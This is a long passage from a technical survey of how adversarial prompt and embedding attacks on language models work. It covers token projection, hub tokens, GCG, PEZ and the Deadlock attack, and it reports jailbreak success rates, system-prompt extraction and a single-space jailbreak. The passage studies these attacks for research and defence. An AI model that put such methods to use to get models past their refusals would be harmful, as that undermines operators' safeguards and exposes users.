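The shakiest assumption is that the optimised vector points in a direction unrelated to real tokens. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) offer a useful check in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, although they studied speech recognition, not attacks. They trained a single linear layer to turn recorded speech into input vectors for a frozen language model, which then transcribed it. They compared 12,000 of these vectors with 163,983 token rows in Gemma-2's input space. The median cosine between a speech vector and its nearest token row was between 0.120 and 0.135, depending on the trained layer, and the largest cosine between any speech vector and any token row was 0.189. The median cosine between a real token and its nearest neighbour was 0.628.

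Random directions in a table of that size would give about 0.10, so vectors that carry enough information for accurate transcription are barely closer to real tokens than random vectors.

The speech vectors were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token row on two Gemma models, but 12.7 to 12.9 times as long on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kielian and colleagues started the layer at the average row length in every model, so training produced the difference. At the Gemma lengths, an ordinary token needs a cosine of at least 0.45 with the vector to be nearer than a row at the origin, and none of the vectors in the Gemma-2 comparison came close. If that model's embedding table had a near-zero row, nearest-token projection would send practically all of them to it. At the Qwen length the threshold is 0.04, which the median vector easily exceeds. With the same training method, the vectors could therefore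 collapse completely onto hubs in one model and not at all in another. This is a calculation from the measurements of Kielian and colleagues, who never converted the vectors to tokens.

A vector that starts at a real token has a cosine of 1 with that token at first, and it stays closer to the token than to a hub at the origin until it has moved at least $R/2$. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) gives some evidence that trained vectors can stay near their starting points. It reports that prompt vectors initialised at class labels often still had those labels among their nearest neighbours by cosine after training. It also reports that in prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often shared the same nearest neighbours, so crowding can have causes other than short rows.

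The opposite problem can occur in methods that replace the vector with its nearest token after every update. If the neighbouring tokens are far away and the step is too small, the projection returns the vector to the token it came from, and the search makes no progress. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) describes this stagnation and introduces PEZ, an algorithm designed to avoid it. PEZ starts from the embeddings of real tokens and keeps an unrounded copy of the prompt. At each step it rounds the copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the unrounded copy. Small updates can then add up until the vector's nearest token changes. Whether the vector is drawn to hubs along the way depends partly on which distance measure the implementation uses to find the nearest token.

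### Moving the origin to the centroid

Many embedding tables have a large shared component, so the centroid $\mu$ of the rows is some way from the origin. Euclidean distances don't depend on where the origin is, so the condition also holds with every length measured from $\mu$. Conversion favours the rows closest to $\mu$ if the optimised vectors contain the shared component, as real token vectors do, but it favours the shortest rows if the optimiser starts near the origin and stays there. These can be different tokens when the shared component is large, so an audit based only on length could flag the wrong ones.

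*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) measured how strongly central points tend to be hubs. For 10,000 points drawn from a normal distribution, the correlation between a point's distance from the mean and the number of neighbour lists it appeared in was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100. When the data form clusters, hubs tend to appear near the centre of each cluster. Related tokens cluster, so an embedding table may well have several local hubs. Vectors that drift towards fragments of code, for example, could then round to a different token from vectors that drift towards French.

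Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a procedure close to the worst case. They wanted to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers, and needed a reproducible supply of strange prompts. For each of 40 positions, they start at the centroid of a small model's embedding table and add a random displacement from a 200-dimensional subspace, scaled to follow the spread of the table's rows. Then they pick the nearest token by Euclidean distance.

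One of the tables used, from Qwen2.5-0.5B, has rows of 896 numbers. A displacement restricted to 200 dimensions is only about $\sqrt{200/896} = 0.47$ times as long as a typical row's distance from the centroid. The highest cosine expected by chance for that table is 0.16, so any row whose distance from the centroid is less than about 0.92 times the typical distance should be closer to the displaced vector than the best-aligned typical row. The true cosines are probably somewhat higher, because the displacement follows the table's spread, but the prompts should still contain many more central tokens than a random draw from the vocabulary would.

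Eshra and colleagues note that the table's geometry determines which tokens the projection selects. Of the prompts they built for Nemotron-Nano-9B from its own table, 54.5% produced answers of 20,000 tokens or more, compared with an estimated 0.93% when they used Qwen3-0.6B's table. They don't need access to the target's weights, because they send it the finished prompt as text. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) also projects to the closest token in Euclidean distance, from a list of allowed tokens, and permits a smaller embedding table than the target's. In both cases the hubs belong to the table that the attacker searches. A token that is central there may be ordinary in the target, so finding hubs in such a prompt would be little evidence of weak points in the target.

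### Cosine matching, token weights and GCG

Expanding the squared distance gives $\|v-e\|^2 = r^2 - 2\left(v\cdot e - \tfrac{1}{2}\|e\|^2\right)$. The nearest token therefore maximises $v\cdot e - \tfrac{1}{2}\|e\|^2$, an inner product minus a penalty for length. The penalty favours short rows, but as $v$ gets longer, the inner product outweighs it and long rows gain the advantage. Other ways of choosing tokens change or drop this penalty.

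Cosine matching divides the inner product by the row's length, so a row's length doesn't affect how well it matches. This removes the advantage of short rows but doesn't necessarily remove hubs. For example, GLM-4.7's near-zero rows share a direction, so vectors pointing that way would all match them. When Nielsen and colleagues compared output rows using a normalised Euclidean distance, the top hubs were still nearly all junk tokens, though OLMo had only two hubs in total. *Hubs in Space* reports that normally distributed random points produce no hubs under cosine distance, but treats this as an exception that rarely applies to real data. A set of movie reviews, compared by cosine, had a skewness of 8.8.

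Another family of attacks optimises weights over tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which each position in the suffix holds one weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. After each gradient step, the algorithm restores these constraints and concentrates the weights on fewer tokens. In one run on a Falcon model, it narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about 10. To produce text, it takes the token with the largest weight at each position.

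This conversion picks the token with the largest weight, regardless of distance. A nearest-token rule would probably return a hub while the weights are still spread evenly, because the mixture is then close to the centroid. Geometry still affects how the weights move, since the gradient for each weight is an inner product with that token's row, but nothing in the method favours short or central rows.

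GCG uses the same inner products to rank possible swaps. Geisler and colleagues explain that search attacks of this kind follow the gradient with respect to the one-hot representation, in which each position has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vector at some position, the one-hot gradient's entry for token $i$ is $g\cdot e_i$, and GCG favours tokens with a large $-g\cdot e_i$. A token with a near-zero row scores about zero whatever the gradient is, so it falls in the middle of the ranking, while GCG draws its proposals from the top.

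A row doesn't have to be very short to be at a large disadvantage. If directions are random, a row of ordinary length needs a cosine about 3.1 standard deviations above zero to rank in the top thousandth of the vocabulary. A row a quarter as long needs a cosine about 12.4 standard deviations above zero, which essentially never happens by chance.

An exception arises when the rows share a large component and the gradient opposes it. Every ordinary row is then penalised for containing that component, while a near-zero row isn't, so the near-zero row can rank first. The opposition needn't be strong. In Gemma-2's table, Kielian and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.13 between token rows. With that mean, if the gradient's cosine with the shared direction were about 0.17, roughly 99.9% of ordinary rows would score below zero. Gradients aren't random, so this could happen regularly, but only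 measurements on real attacks can show how often.

Otherwise GCG should favour long rows. Long rows mostly belong to rarer tokens in GPT-2 and to more frequent ones in Pythia, so even a strong preference for them would not always look like a preference for badly trained tokens. Inner products can also create hubs. When Nielsen and colleagues compared output rows by a softmax over inner products, Llama's top hubs were fragments of code such as ".scalablytyped" and "GuidId". They used other tokens as queries, whereas GCG uses gradients, so the same fragments may not dominate GCG's proposals.

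| Attack family | How it chooses tokens | Predicted effect of short or central rows |
|---|---|---|
| Free optimisation, then nearest token by Euclidean distance | Inner product minus a length penalty | Strong attraction, unless the vectors are very long or stay near real tokens |
| PEZ | Nearest token at every step, starting from real tokens | Weak at first; later depends on the distance and on how far the vectors move |
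| Nearest token by cosine | Direction only | No advantage for short rows; rows with a shared direction can still be hubs |
| Relaxation over token weights | Largest weight | No attraction from distance |
| GCG | Inner product with the negative gradient, then a test on the model | Short rows seldom proposed, unless the gradient opposes a shared component |

### Tokens inside the convex hull

Central rows also appear in a separate argument about which tokens a model can output. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and every point in it is a weighted average of them. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved that if a token's output vector lies inside the hull of the vocabulary's output vectors, some other token always has a higher probability.

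The proof is short. Let the token's output vector $u_t$ be strictly inside the hull, and let $h$ be any non-zero final state. For a small enough $\varepsilon > 0$, the point $u_t + \varepsilon h$ is still inside, so it equals a weighted average $\sum_i a_i u_i$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Taking the inner product with $h$ gives

$$h\cdot u_t + \varepsilon\|h\|^2 = \sum_i a_i\,(h\cdot u_i) \leq \max_i\, h\cdot u_i.$$

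So $h\cdot u_t$ is strictly below the highest score, and the model can never emit the token at temperature zero. At higher temperatures it can, but with probability below one half, because another token is always more likely. This assumes that the scores include no separate bias term for each token.

Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in small, older recurrent language models, using an approximate method to find interior words. The method classified 6,155 words as interior in one model with 50-dimensional vectors, but only 2,064 with 200 dimensions. This drop is expected, since extra dimensions give each vector more directions in which to stick out.

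Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test that also handles bias terms. For each token, they search for a state $h$ that gives it the highest score, starting with the token's own output vector. If another token scores higher, they reflect $h$ across the boundary where the two scores are equal and repeat. If this fails after 2,500 steps, they use linear programming, which either finds such a state or proves that none exists. They found tokens that can never score highest, mostly rare fragments and noise, in 13 of 143 translation models, but none in the seven language models they tested, including GPT-2. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) also reports finding none in two other transformer language models.

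This conflicts with *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens*, which identifies tokens in GPT-2 that no final state can rank first. The evidence from Grivas and colleagues is stronger, because their search found an explicit winning state for every token, usually in one or two steps. A rough calculation also supports their result. If $h$ points from the centroid towards a token's vector, the token wins when its distance from the centroid exceeds the largest projection that any other row would have in that direction by chance. For a table of GPT-2's size, that projection is about 0.17 of the typical distance from the centroid, while the odd tokens in GPT2-small are typically at 0.45 of that distance. They could still lose to other odd tokens farther out in the same direction, but being close to the centroid is not enough to stop them from winning.

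Both results could be partly right if the winning states exist mathematically but GPT-2 never produces them. The network normalises its final state before scoring, which restricts the values $h$ can take, and Grivas and colleagues suggest that some tokens may be hard to produce even though the geometry allows them. This might help explain why a model fails to repeat a glitch token. It has little bearing on adversarial prompts, because the attacker supplies the token as input and the model doesn't have to produce it.

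## Experiments that optimise embeddings and convert them back to tokens

An attacker who optimises vectors and then replaces each one with its nearest token can run into two problems. The first is the projection gap, where the text may not work because the tokens are too different from the vectors they replace. The second is collapse, where the vectors convert to only a few hub tokens. The distance condition predicts collapse for vectors of ordinary length that aren't near any real token. Either problem can occur without the other, because a vector can convert to an ordinary word and lose its whole effect, and a prompt made of hub tokens might still work. Several experiments document the projection gap, but hardly anyone has measured collapse, because most studies report whether the converted text works but not which tokens it contains.

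### Methods that check the tokens during the search

The simplest way to avoid the projection gap is to score the tokens instead of the vectors. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* describes a search that projects each candidate to tokens and computes the loss from those tokens, because the attacker can only send text to the model. Each candidate's score therefore includes any damage from the projection.

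PEZ also rounds at every step. Wen and colleagues contrast this with rounding a soft prompt only after training, which badly degrades performance. A soft prompt is a set of input vectors trained to make an otherwise unchanged model do a task. They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to find eight-token prompts for an image generator. The prompt for a picture of a campfire under the Milky Way included "milkyway" and "campfire". The prompts also contained emoji and strings that aren't words.

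On images from LAION, a large web collection, the pictures generated from these prompts scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals. A soft prompt of the same length, optimised on CLIP and never rounded to tokens, scored 0.408, probably because its vectors fitted CLIP too closely to carry over to the generator. The rounded prompts also contain words that describe the picture, which one would not expect from a collapse onto hubs, at least in CLIP's embedding table.

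The projected gradient descent attack of Geisler and colleagues avoids nearest tokens by optimising weights over the vocabulary. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, went back to optimising vectors freely and converting them only at the end. Their method, Regularized Relaxation, adds a penalty to the attack's loss $\mathcal{L}$,

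$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|v_i - \mu\|^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are the suffix vectors, $\mu$ is the average row of the embedding table and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. They argue that moving towards the average helps the vectors approach real tokens. In Llama-2 the average row is close to zero, and in practice they get the same effect from weight decay. At the end, each vector becomes the nearest token by Euclidean distance.

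They compared the method with GCG, projected gradient descent, and a continuous attack without this pull by Schwinn and colleagues (2024). The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests for which each attack counted as successful at the lower of their two scoring thresholds.

| Model | GCG | Projected gradient descent | Continuous attack without the pull | Regularized Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
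| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19% | 63% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 47.5% | 25% | 19.5% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.5% | 46% | 30% | 67% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 43% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 52% |

Some of these models may answer part of the requests without any suffix, so the lower figures don't prove that the converted text had any effect. But the gap between the last two columns is large on every model, which suggests that a vector's location before conversion matters a lot.

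This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of hubs, because under the distance condition, pulling vectors towards the average should make a collapse more likely. Either the pull is too weak to cause one, or some of the vectors do land on central tokens and the attack works anyway. We can't tell which from success rates. The method is still well suited to testing whether hub tokens are weak points, because varying $\lambda$ would change how many vectors end up on central tokens.

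### One vector that stalls a reasoning model

The clearest test of projection comes from work on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a single input vector that would stop such a model from finishing. They placed the vector in front of a maths problem and trained it to make the model more likely to write words such as "Wait" or "But" after each step. Their main test model was R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. With the vector, R1-Llama reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 problems tested from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Without the vector, it reached the limit on 2% of them, and its answers averaged 921 tokens.

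They then replaced the vector with its nearest token by Euclidean distance. The loss typically returned to its level before training, so the token kept essentially none of the vector's effect.

To find out why, they trained two vectors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, from different random seeds and measured the loss along the straight line between them,

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_1 + \alpha\, e_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

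The loss was low at both ends of the line and fairly stable close to them, so each vector still works after a small displacement. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the points on the line to their nearest tokens, the loss was high everywhere, including at the two ends. They conclude that rounding often moves an optimised vector farther than the attack can tolerate.

This convincingly demonstrates the projection gap, but the test can't show whether the points collapse onto hubs. The loss would be high along the whole line whether every point rounded to the same hub or they rounded to different tokens that were all useless.

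### Distance is only part of the explanation

If the attack fails because rounding moves the vector too far, training it to work despite larger displacements might help. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding random noise to the vector at every training step. Training still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, about ten times that of the values in R1-Llama's embedding table (about 0.02), but the rounded version failed at every noise level.

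This result is strange because noise of that size displaces the vector by about ten times the length of an ordinary token's embedding. The nearest token would be farther away than that only if the vector had grown to around ten times the ordinary length. Training with noise may have made the vectors longer, because Llama models rescale the vector at each position before the first layer uses it, so the same noise has less effect on a longer vector. Lengthening the vectors would also move them farther from every token.

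Alternatively, the direction of the displacement may matter more than its length. Random noise in thousands of dimensions spreads over all of them, so very little of it lies along any particular direction. Rounding, by contrast, removes the whole difference between the vector and the token, which contains everything the training has added. A vector could therefore keep its effect under a lot of random noise and still lose it when rounded. The published loss curves don't show which explanation is right, but in either case a single "tolerance" radius is too simple a description.

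Zhang and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the nearest token, including using cosine similarity and first reducing the embeddings to their main directions of variation. All of them failed. The cosine result is this experiment's best evidence about hubs. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it should have helped if the vectors failed only because their nearest tokens were hubs with short embeddings. It didn't, so the projection gap probably doesn't depend on vectors being mapped to these short hubs.

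The paper doesn't name the tokens that the vectors were converted to, and we can't work them out from the distance condition without knowing the vectors' lengths. With the optimiser settings used, each coordinate could move by up to about 1 during training, or fifty times the typical size of a coordinate. The final vectors could therefore have been short enough for a hub to capture them, or much too long.

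### Projecting inside the search

Zhang and colleagues also tried rounding the vector to a token every 300 training steps and continuing training from there. The loss jumped after each rounding and then recovered, but the jumps didn't get smaller over time. With ten vectors instead of one, the loss recovered faster, but the jumps were still large. After each restart from a token, the search found a good vector again, but it never found one whose loss stayed low after rounding.

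Rounding to the nearest tokens during the search can produce working text in other settings. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, used PEZ to test their defence against harmful requests. On Gemma 2 9B without the defence, PEZ succeeded on 57.1% of requests, according to human raters, when the attacker controlled 60 tokens and had ten tries. A continuous attack on the same model, which adjusted the vectors of the request itself and never converted them to tokens, succeeded on 95.3%, according to an AI judge. The judges and the number of adjustable positions differ, so the 38-point difference doesn't measure the projection gap.

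One likely reason for the difference is that PEZ computes every gradient at real tokens, so it optimises only for effects that tokens can produce. In the Deadlock experiment, the search spent 300 steps at a time optimising in the space between tokens, then lost whatever it had gained there. The tasks are also very different, and perhaps no single token in R1-Llama's vocabulary could do what the vector did.

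### Attacks that barely move

Two studies of continuous attacks on the request's own vectors suggest that many of these attacks never move into a special region of the embedding space, such as an empty part that training never covered. If successful attacks did move into such a region, the anomalous tokens nearest to it would be obvious candidates for weak points.

Easley and Farquhar wanted to limit the strength of their continuous attack, but they had little room to do so by restricting how far the vectors could move. In successful attacks without any limits, the ratio of lengths and the cosine between each optimised embedding and its starting point were both "very close to 1". They restricted the attacker in other ways instead, for example by fixing most of the numbers in each vector. Even when the attacker could change only 112 of the 3,584 numbers, attacks succeeded at least about half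 the time on the models without their strongest defence.

A vector that close to its starting token will usually round back to it. Based on the spacing that Kielian and colleagues measured in Gemma-2's embedding table, and assuming embeddings of equal length, the vector's cosine with the original token would typically have to fall to about 0.90 before a neighbouring token became closer.

In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) optimised the embeddings of the tokens already in a harmful request, without adding new tokens, on four chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of the requests in one benchmark and 38% to 50% in another, counting only successes that two AI judges agreed on. Replacing each optimised vector with its nearest token by cosine similarity recovered the original request word for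 word on all four models.

So the projection gap can be total even when every vector converts back to its original token. A token's Voronoi cell is the set of points closer to it than to any other token, and these attacks succeed with every vector still in the cell where it started. Converting the vectors to text therefore gives the plain request, and the embedding table can't be pulling them towards hubs.

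The closeness itself is weak evidence. Easley and Farquhar mention it only once and give no figures. Li and colleagues' method partly produces it, because their loss penalises moving away from the original embeddings and they take few, small steps. Over a full run, each coordinate can move by about 0.03 at most, compared with about 1 in the Deadlock experiment. The penalty has a tiny weight, so the step limit is probably the main constraint on movement. An unchanged prompt also shows only that no vector crossed a boundary, and some could have come very close to one.

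The number of vectors may also matter. The Deadlock attack relied on one vector for its whole effect, while these attacks spread theirs over every token of a request, so each vector can move less. Gradient descent also tends to find a solution near its starting point if one exists, so finding successful attacks near ordinary tokens doesn't rule out other, perhaps stronger, attacks in unusual parts of the embedding space.

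Still, these results considerably weaken the idea of special regions. If small adjustments to almost any harmful request are enough, the vulnerability surrounds ordinary tokens, and a developer wouldn't find it by looking for odd rows in the embedding table. The results also help explain why converting the embeddings back to text is so hard. The adjustments are smaller than the spacing between tokens, so rounding to the nearest token erases them.

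### Reading soft prompts through their nearest tokens

Research on soft prompts is another place to look for cases where optimised embeddings convert to anomalous tokens. Soft prompts are trained in much the same way as continuous attacks, but to do a task well. Researchers have often looked up the tokens nearest to a soft prompt to try to interpret it, so there are more published examples of these lookups than in the attack literature.

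Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the tokens nearest to a soft prompt can reveal little about what the prompt does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and added a penalty that kept the vectors near the embeddings of an unrelated text. The 62 texts they used included instructions for other tasks, random sentences and a line of computer code. On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens had a word overlap of at least 94% with the chosen text, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with an unconstrained soft prompt. On the fifth, the overlap was 86% and the loss of accuracy was 2.3%. Prompts whose nearest tokens correctly described the task did no better than prompts whose nearest tokens were irrelevant to it.

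The explanation again involves Voronoi cells. Infinitely many vectors round to each token, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within the same cell. Khashabi and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in larger models, with an accuracy loss of 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. It was weaker for prompts of four tokens, where the overlap fell below 60%, presumably because four vectors have little room to encode a task.

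This supports what the attacks of Li and colleagues suggested, since a working solution seems to exist next to almost any text. We learn very little from the experiment about where vectors land when nobody steers them, because Khashabi and colleagues started every search at the chosen text, even the unconstrained searches used for comparison. They also defined "nearest" as the largest inner product, which disadvantages rows with small norms, so the experiment doesn't test the Euclidean prediction. They mention that unconstrained prompts round to seemingly irrelevant tokens. In their examples of imperfect matches, the mismatched words are "terrible", "Category", "Messi" and "GoPro". These are ordinary words, and the first two are obviously connected to the tasks.

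*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey et al., 2023) argues that comparing soft prompts with words can mislead because soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. This seems to conflict with the attacks that stay close to their original tokens. I expect both can happen, depending on the starting point, the step size and the length of training.

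 Few-step attacks that start at real words have little chance to leave, while long training from a random start can end up almost anywhere.

A distinct region may also just be empty space. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a four-vector soft prompt that makes Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. Its nearest tokens by cosine are "London" and unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines of around 0.09. Gemma 3 has about 262,000 tokens and this version uses vectors of 2,560 numbers, so the nearest token to a vector pointing in a random direction would also have a cosine of about 0.09. The list of nearest tokens is therefore close to random. If the embedding table had a central row, the distance condition predicts that rounding these vectors by Euclidean distance would send nearly all of them to that row, unless they were very long. Rounding by cosine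 scatters them over ordinary words instead.

Other soft prompts have more sensible neighbours. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* reports that the five nearest tokens to a trained vector form tight clusters of related words. For prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the nearest tokens often included words like "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of the questions are about nature or science. If several vectors share a neighbour here, the task is a more likely reason than hubness.

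*WARP* (2021) comes closest to a tally, listing the nearest tokens by cosine similarity for soft prompts trained on eight language tasks. The model is RoBERTa, a 2019 network that fills in missing words. The lists contain some ordinary words, such as "Paramount" and "Firefly", along with many word fragments and strange runs of characters. Many vectors are still nearest to the mask token, which marks a missing word and was the starting point for most of the tasks. On one task where training achieved little, every listed prompt vector was still nearest to the mask token.

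The same long run of repeated characters appears in the lists for four different tasks because three of them started from the finished solution to the fourth. The repetition therefore doesn't show that separate optimisations collapsed onto the same tokens, and the ordinary words listed for tasks that started separately don't overlap. RoBERTa uses GPT-2's vocabulary, which contains many barely trained strings, and some of the odd strings in the lists could well be among them. *WARP* doesn't test whether they are, and it doesn't compare its results with random vectors, which might have mapped to the same strings.

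Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, consider nearest-token readings of soft prompts too unreliable to use, and instead have the model describe the soft prompt while processing it. Replacing trained vectors with their nearest tokens also commonly makes a prompt less effective, but this projection gap can be small. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that a model that finds objects in images kept most of the improvement from its trained vectors when each was replaced with its nearest text token. The trained vectors there seem to act as general instructions, for which existing words may be good enough substitutes.

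### Measuring a collapse onto hubs

The known examples of tokens that optimised embeddings land on are too few and too varied to support a general claim. They include the original words of a request, words that describe a picture, foreign words with chance-level cosines, and the odd strings in RoBERTa. Most come from cosine or inner-product matching, but the strongest prediction is about Euclidean distance. The two experiments that used Euclidean distance on optimised suffixes or prefixes, Regularized Relaxation and Deadlock, are best known for their success rates and losses.

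A proper measurement wouldn't be hard. It would record each optimised vector's length, its nearest token under both Euclidean distance and cosine, and how often that token is the nearest neighbour of other rows in the embedding table. It would also convert random vectors of the same length, because if a hub is the nearest token to 90% of both the optimised and the random vectors, that reflects the table's geometry and has no special connection to the attack. Replacing the hub with an ordinary token and running the prompt again would then show whether the hub itself contributes anything.

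## Counts of the tokens that appear in successful attacks

GCG builds its suffixes directly from tokens, so it never has to round a vector to a token. Researchers can therefore count the tokens in successful suffixes and check whether anomalous ones appear more often than expected by chance. The best-known count did find glitch tokens, but most others found punctuation, code and everyday words, and researchers have rarely calculated the rate expected by chance.

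### Glitch tokens in attacks on LLaMA-2

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, ran GCG mostly against LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta. Getting past refusals was only one of their goals. Other attacks made the model reveal its hidden system prompt (the operator's instructions), promise a customer a refund, write without stopping, or end the conversation at once. They pooled all their runs, counted how often each token appeared, and saw three groups recurring:

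- brackets, other punctuation and fragments of code, which can make the model act as if it were completing a program;
- a piece of the marker that separates the user's messages from the model's, which can confuse the model about who is speaking;
- glitch tokens, of which they list "Mediabestanden", "oreferrer", "springframework", "WorldCat" and "Webachiv".

As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported glitch tokens in a LLaMA tokenizer before. They found these tokens by optimising attacks, without inspecting the vocabulary. They blame poor oversight of how developers build tokenizers. The strings come from repetitive web pages, and there is no practical need to store them as single tokens, so the researchers recommend auditing the tokenizer or building it from better text.

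The count shows a preference for these five tokens. GCG could normally choose from 25,420 tokens, so if it chose uniformly at random, the five would make up about one token in 5,000, far too few to stand out in a frequency list. The count doesn't show a preference for under-trained tokens as a class, because Geiping and colleagues picked out the five after seeing which tokens were frequent, and hundreds of other under-trained tokens might never appear. The pool also mixes successful runs with failed ones. The token "springframework" is the name of a popular Java library, so it may have appeared fairly often in the training data.

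### Attacks with restricted vocabularies

Geiping and colleagues also limited GCG to smaller sets of tokens. The table gives the success rates of individual prompts that they published for LLaMA-2-7b-chat. They define success as the share of the target text that the model reproduces, averaged over 50 outputs.

| Allowed tokens | Size of set | Reveal the system prompt | Output a fixed number | End the conversation | Promise a refund |
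|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (the default) | 25,420 | 69–73% | 100% | 100% | 91–100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Chinese | 700 | 63% | – | – | – |
| Single characters | 94 | – | 31% | 73–100% | – |

All five listed glitch tokens are made of Latin letters, so none of them can appear in the lower four rows. The larger restricted sets might contain other under-trained tokens, such as rare symbols. The 94 single characters are very unlikely to include any, because they are ordinary keyboard letters, digits and punctuation marks, yet attacks using only these characters ended the conversation every time. These selected examples don't give typical success rates, but they prove that an attack can work without glitch tokens. Geiping and colleagues also conclude that glitch tokens and the other mechanisms are "never necessary".

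Code tokens seem to matter more than glitch tokens. When Geiping and colleagues removed brackets, dots and programming keywords from the ASCII set, only about 1,400 tokens in all, attacks on the system prompt became less effective. A matching experiment for glitch tokens would remove only those tokens from the set and compare success rates over many runs.

### Ordinary tokens in other attacks

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to write whole prompts of 20 tokens that make a model output a chosen sentence. They took 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful text, and attacked LLaMA-2 and Vicuna chat models. The prompts contained a lot of punctuation, and the other frequent tokens often matched the source of the target. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "ipedia", although neither appeared in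 the targets.

This suggests another explanation for the LLaMA-2 glitch tokens. "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files"), "WorldCat" and "Webachiv" (a misspelling of the German for "web archive") all look like boilerplate from Wikipedia pages. GCG may select them more because they are associated with pages very unlike a chat than because they are poorly trained.

Cherepanova and Zou also compared successful and failed prompts by how many of their tokens came from the target sentence. On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens in a prompt did, but prompts with more of them weren't significantly more successful (correlation 0.06). So a type of token can appear regularly in attacks without predicting which attacks work. Cherepanova and Zou didn't make this comparison for glitch tokens.

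There is less evidence from newer models. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. Like Geisler and colleagues, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues optimised weights over the vocabulary. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader, 100 added tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The sequences typically consisted of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The paper gives no frequencies for these tokens, but its description fits the prediction that optimising token weights does not bias the search towards short or central rows.

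### Single characters

The simplest attack to count has only one token. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, appended one character to the end of the model's input, after the label that introduces its reply. With a single space appended, Vicuna-7B answered all 100 harmful requests, up from 3 without it. Mistral-7B answered 58, up from 21, and Llama-2-7B answered none in either case. The researchers counted any output without a refusal phrase as harmful, which agreed with their own reading in 74 of 80 cases.

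They then ran GCG on Vicuna-7B with a one-token suffix chosen from the whole vocabulary. The five tokens it selected most often were two letters and three punctuation marks. Their success rates ranged from 12% to 81%, all lower than the space's. GCG kept switching between tokens, so these may not be the best available, but the result gives no evidence of a role for glitch tokens.

A space is a very common character but a fairly rare token, because tokenizers usually merge it with the word that follows. When Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 web texts, the token after a lone space was most often a number. They argue that the space prompts the model to begin a numbered list where it would otherwise refuse. The effect seems to come from the contexts in which the model saw the space during training, so the space is nearly the opposite of a token the model never learned. The attack requires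 control over the chat template, which an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot doesn't have.

### Excluding glitch tokens from the search

Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis* explains that choosing a glitch token wastes an optimisation step because the token makes the model produce random text. Vauban, a toolkit that includes GCG, therefore has an optional setting that removes every token whose vector length is more than three standard deviations from the average. The analysis doesn't compare attacks with and without this filter, so it gives the developers' expectation about glitch tokens but no evidence of how the tokens affect success rates.

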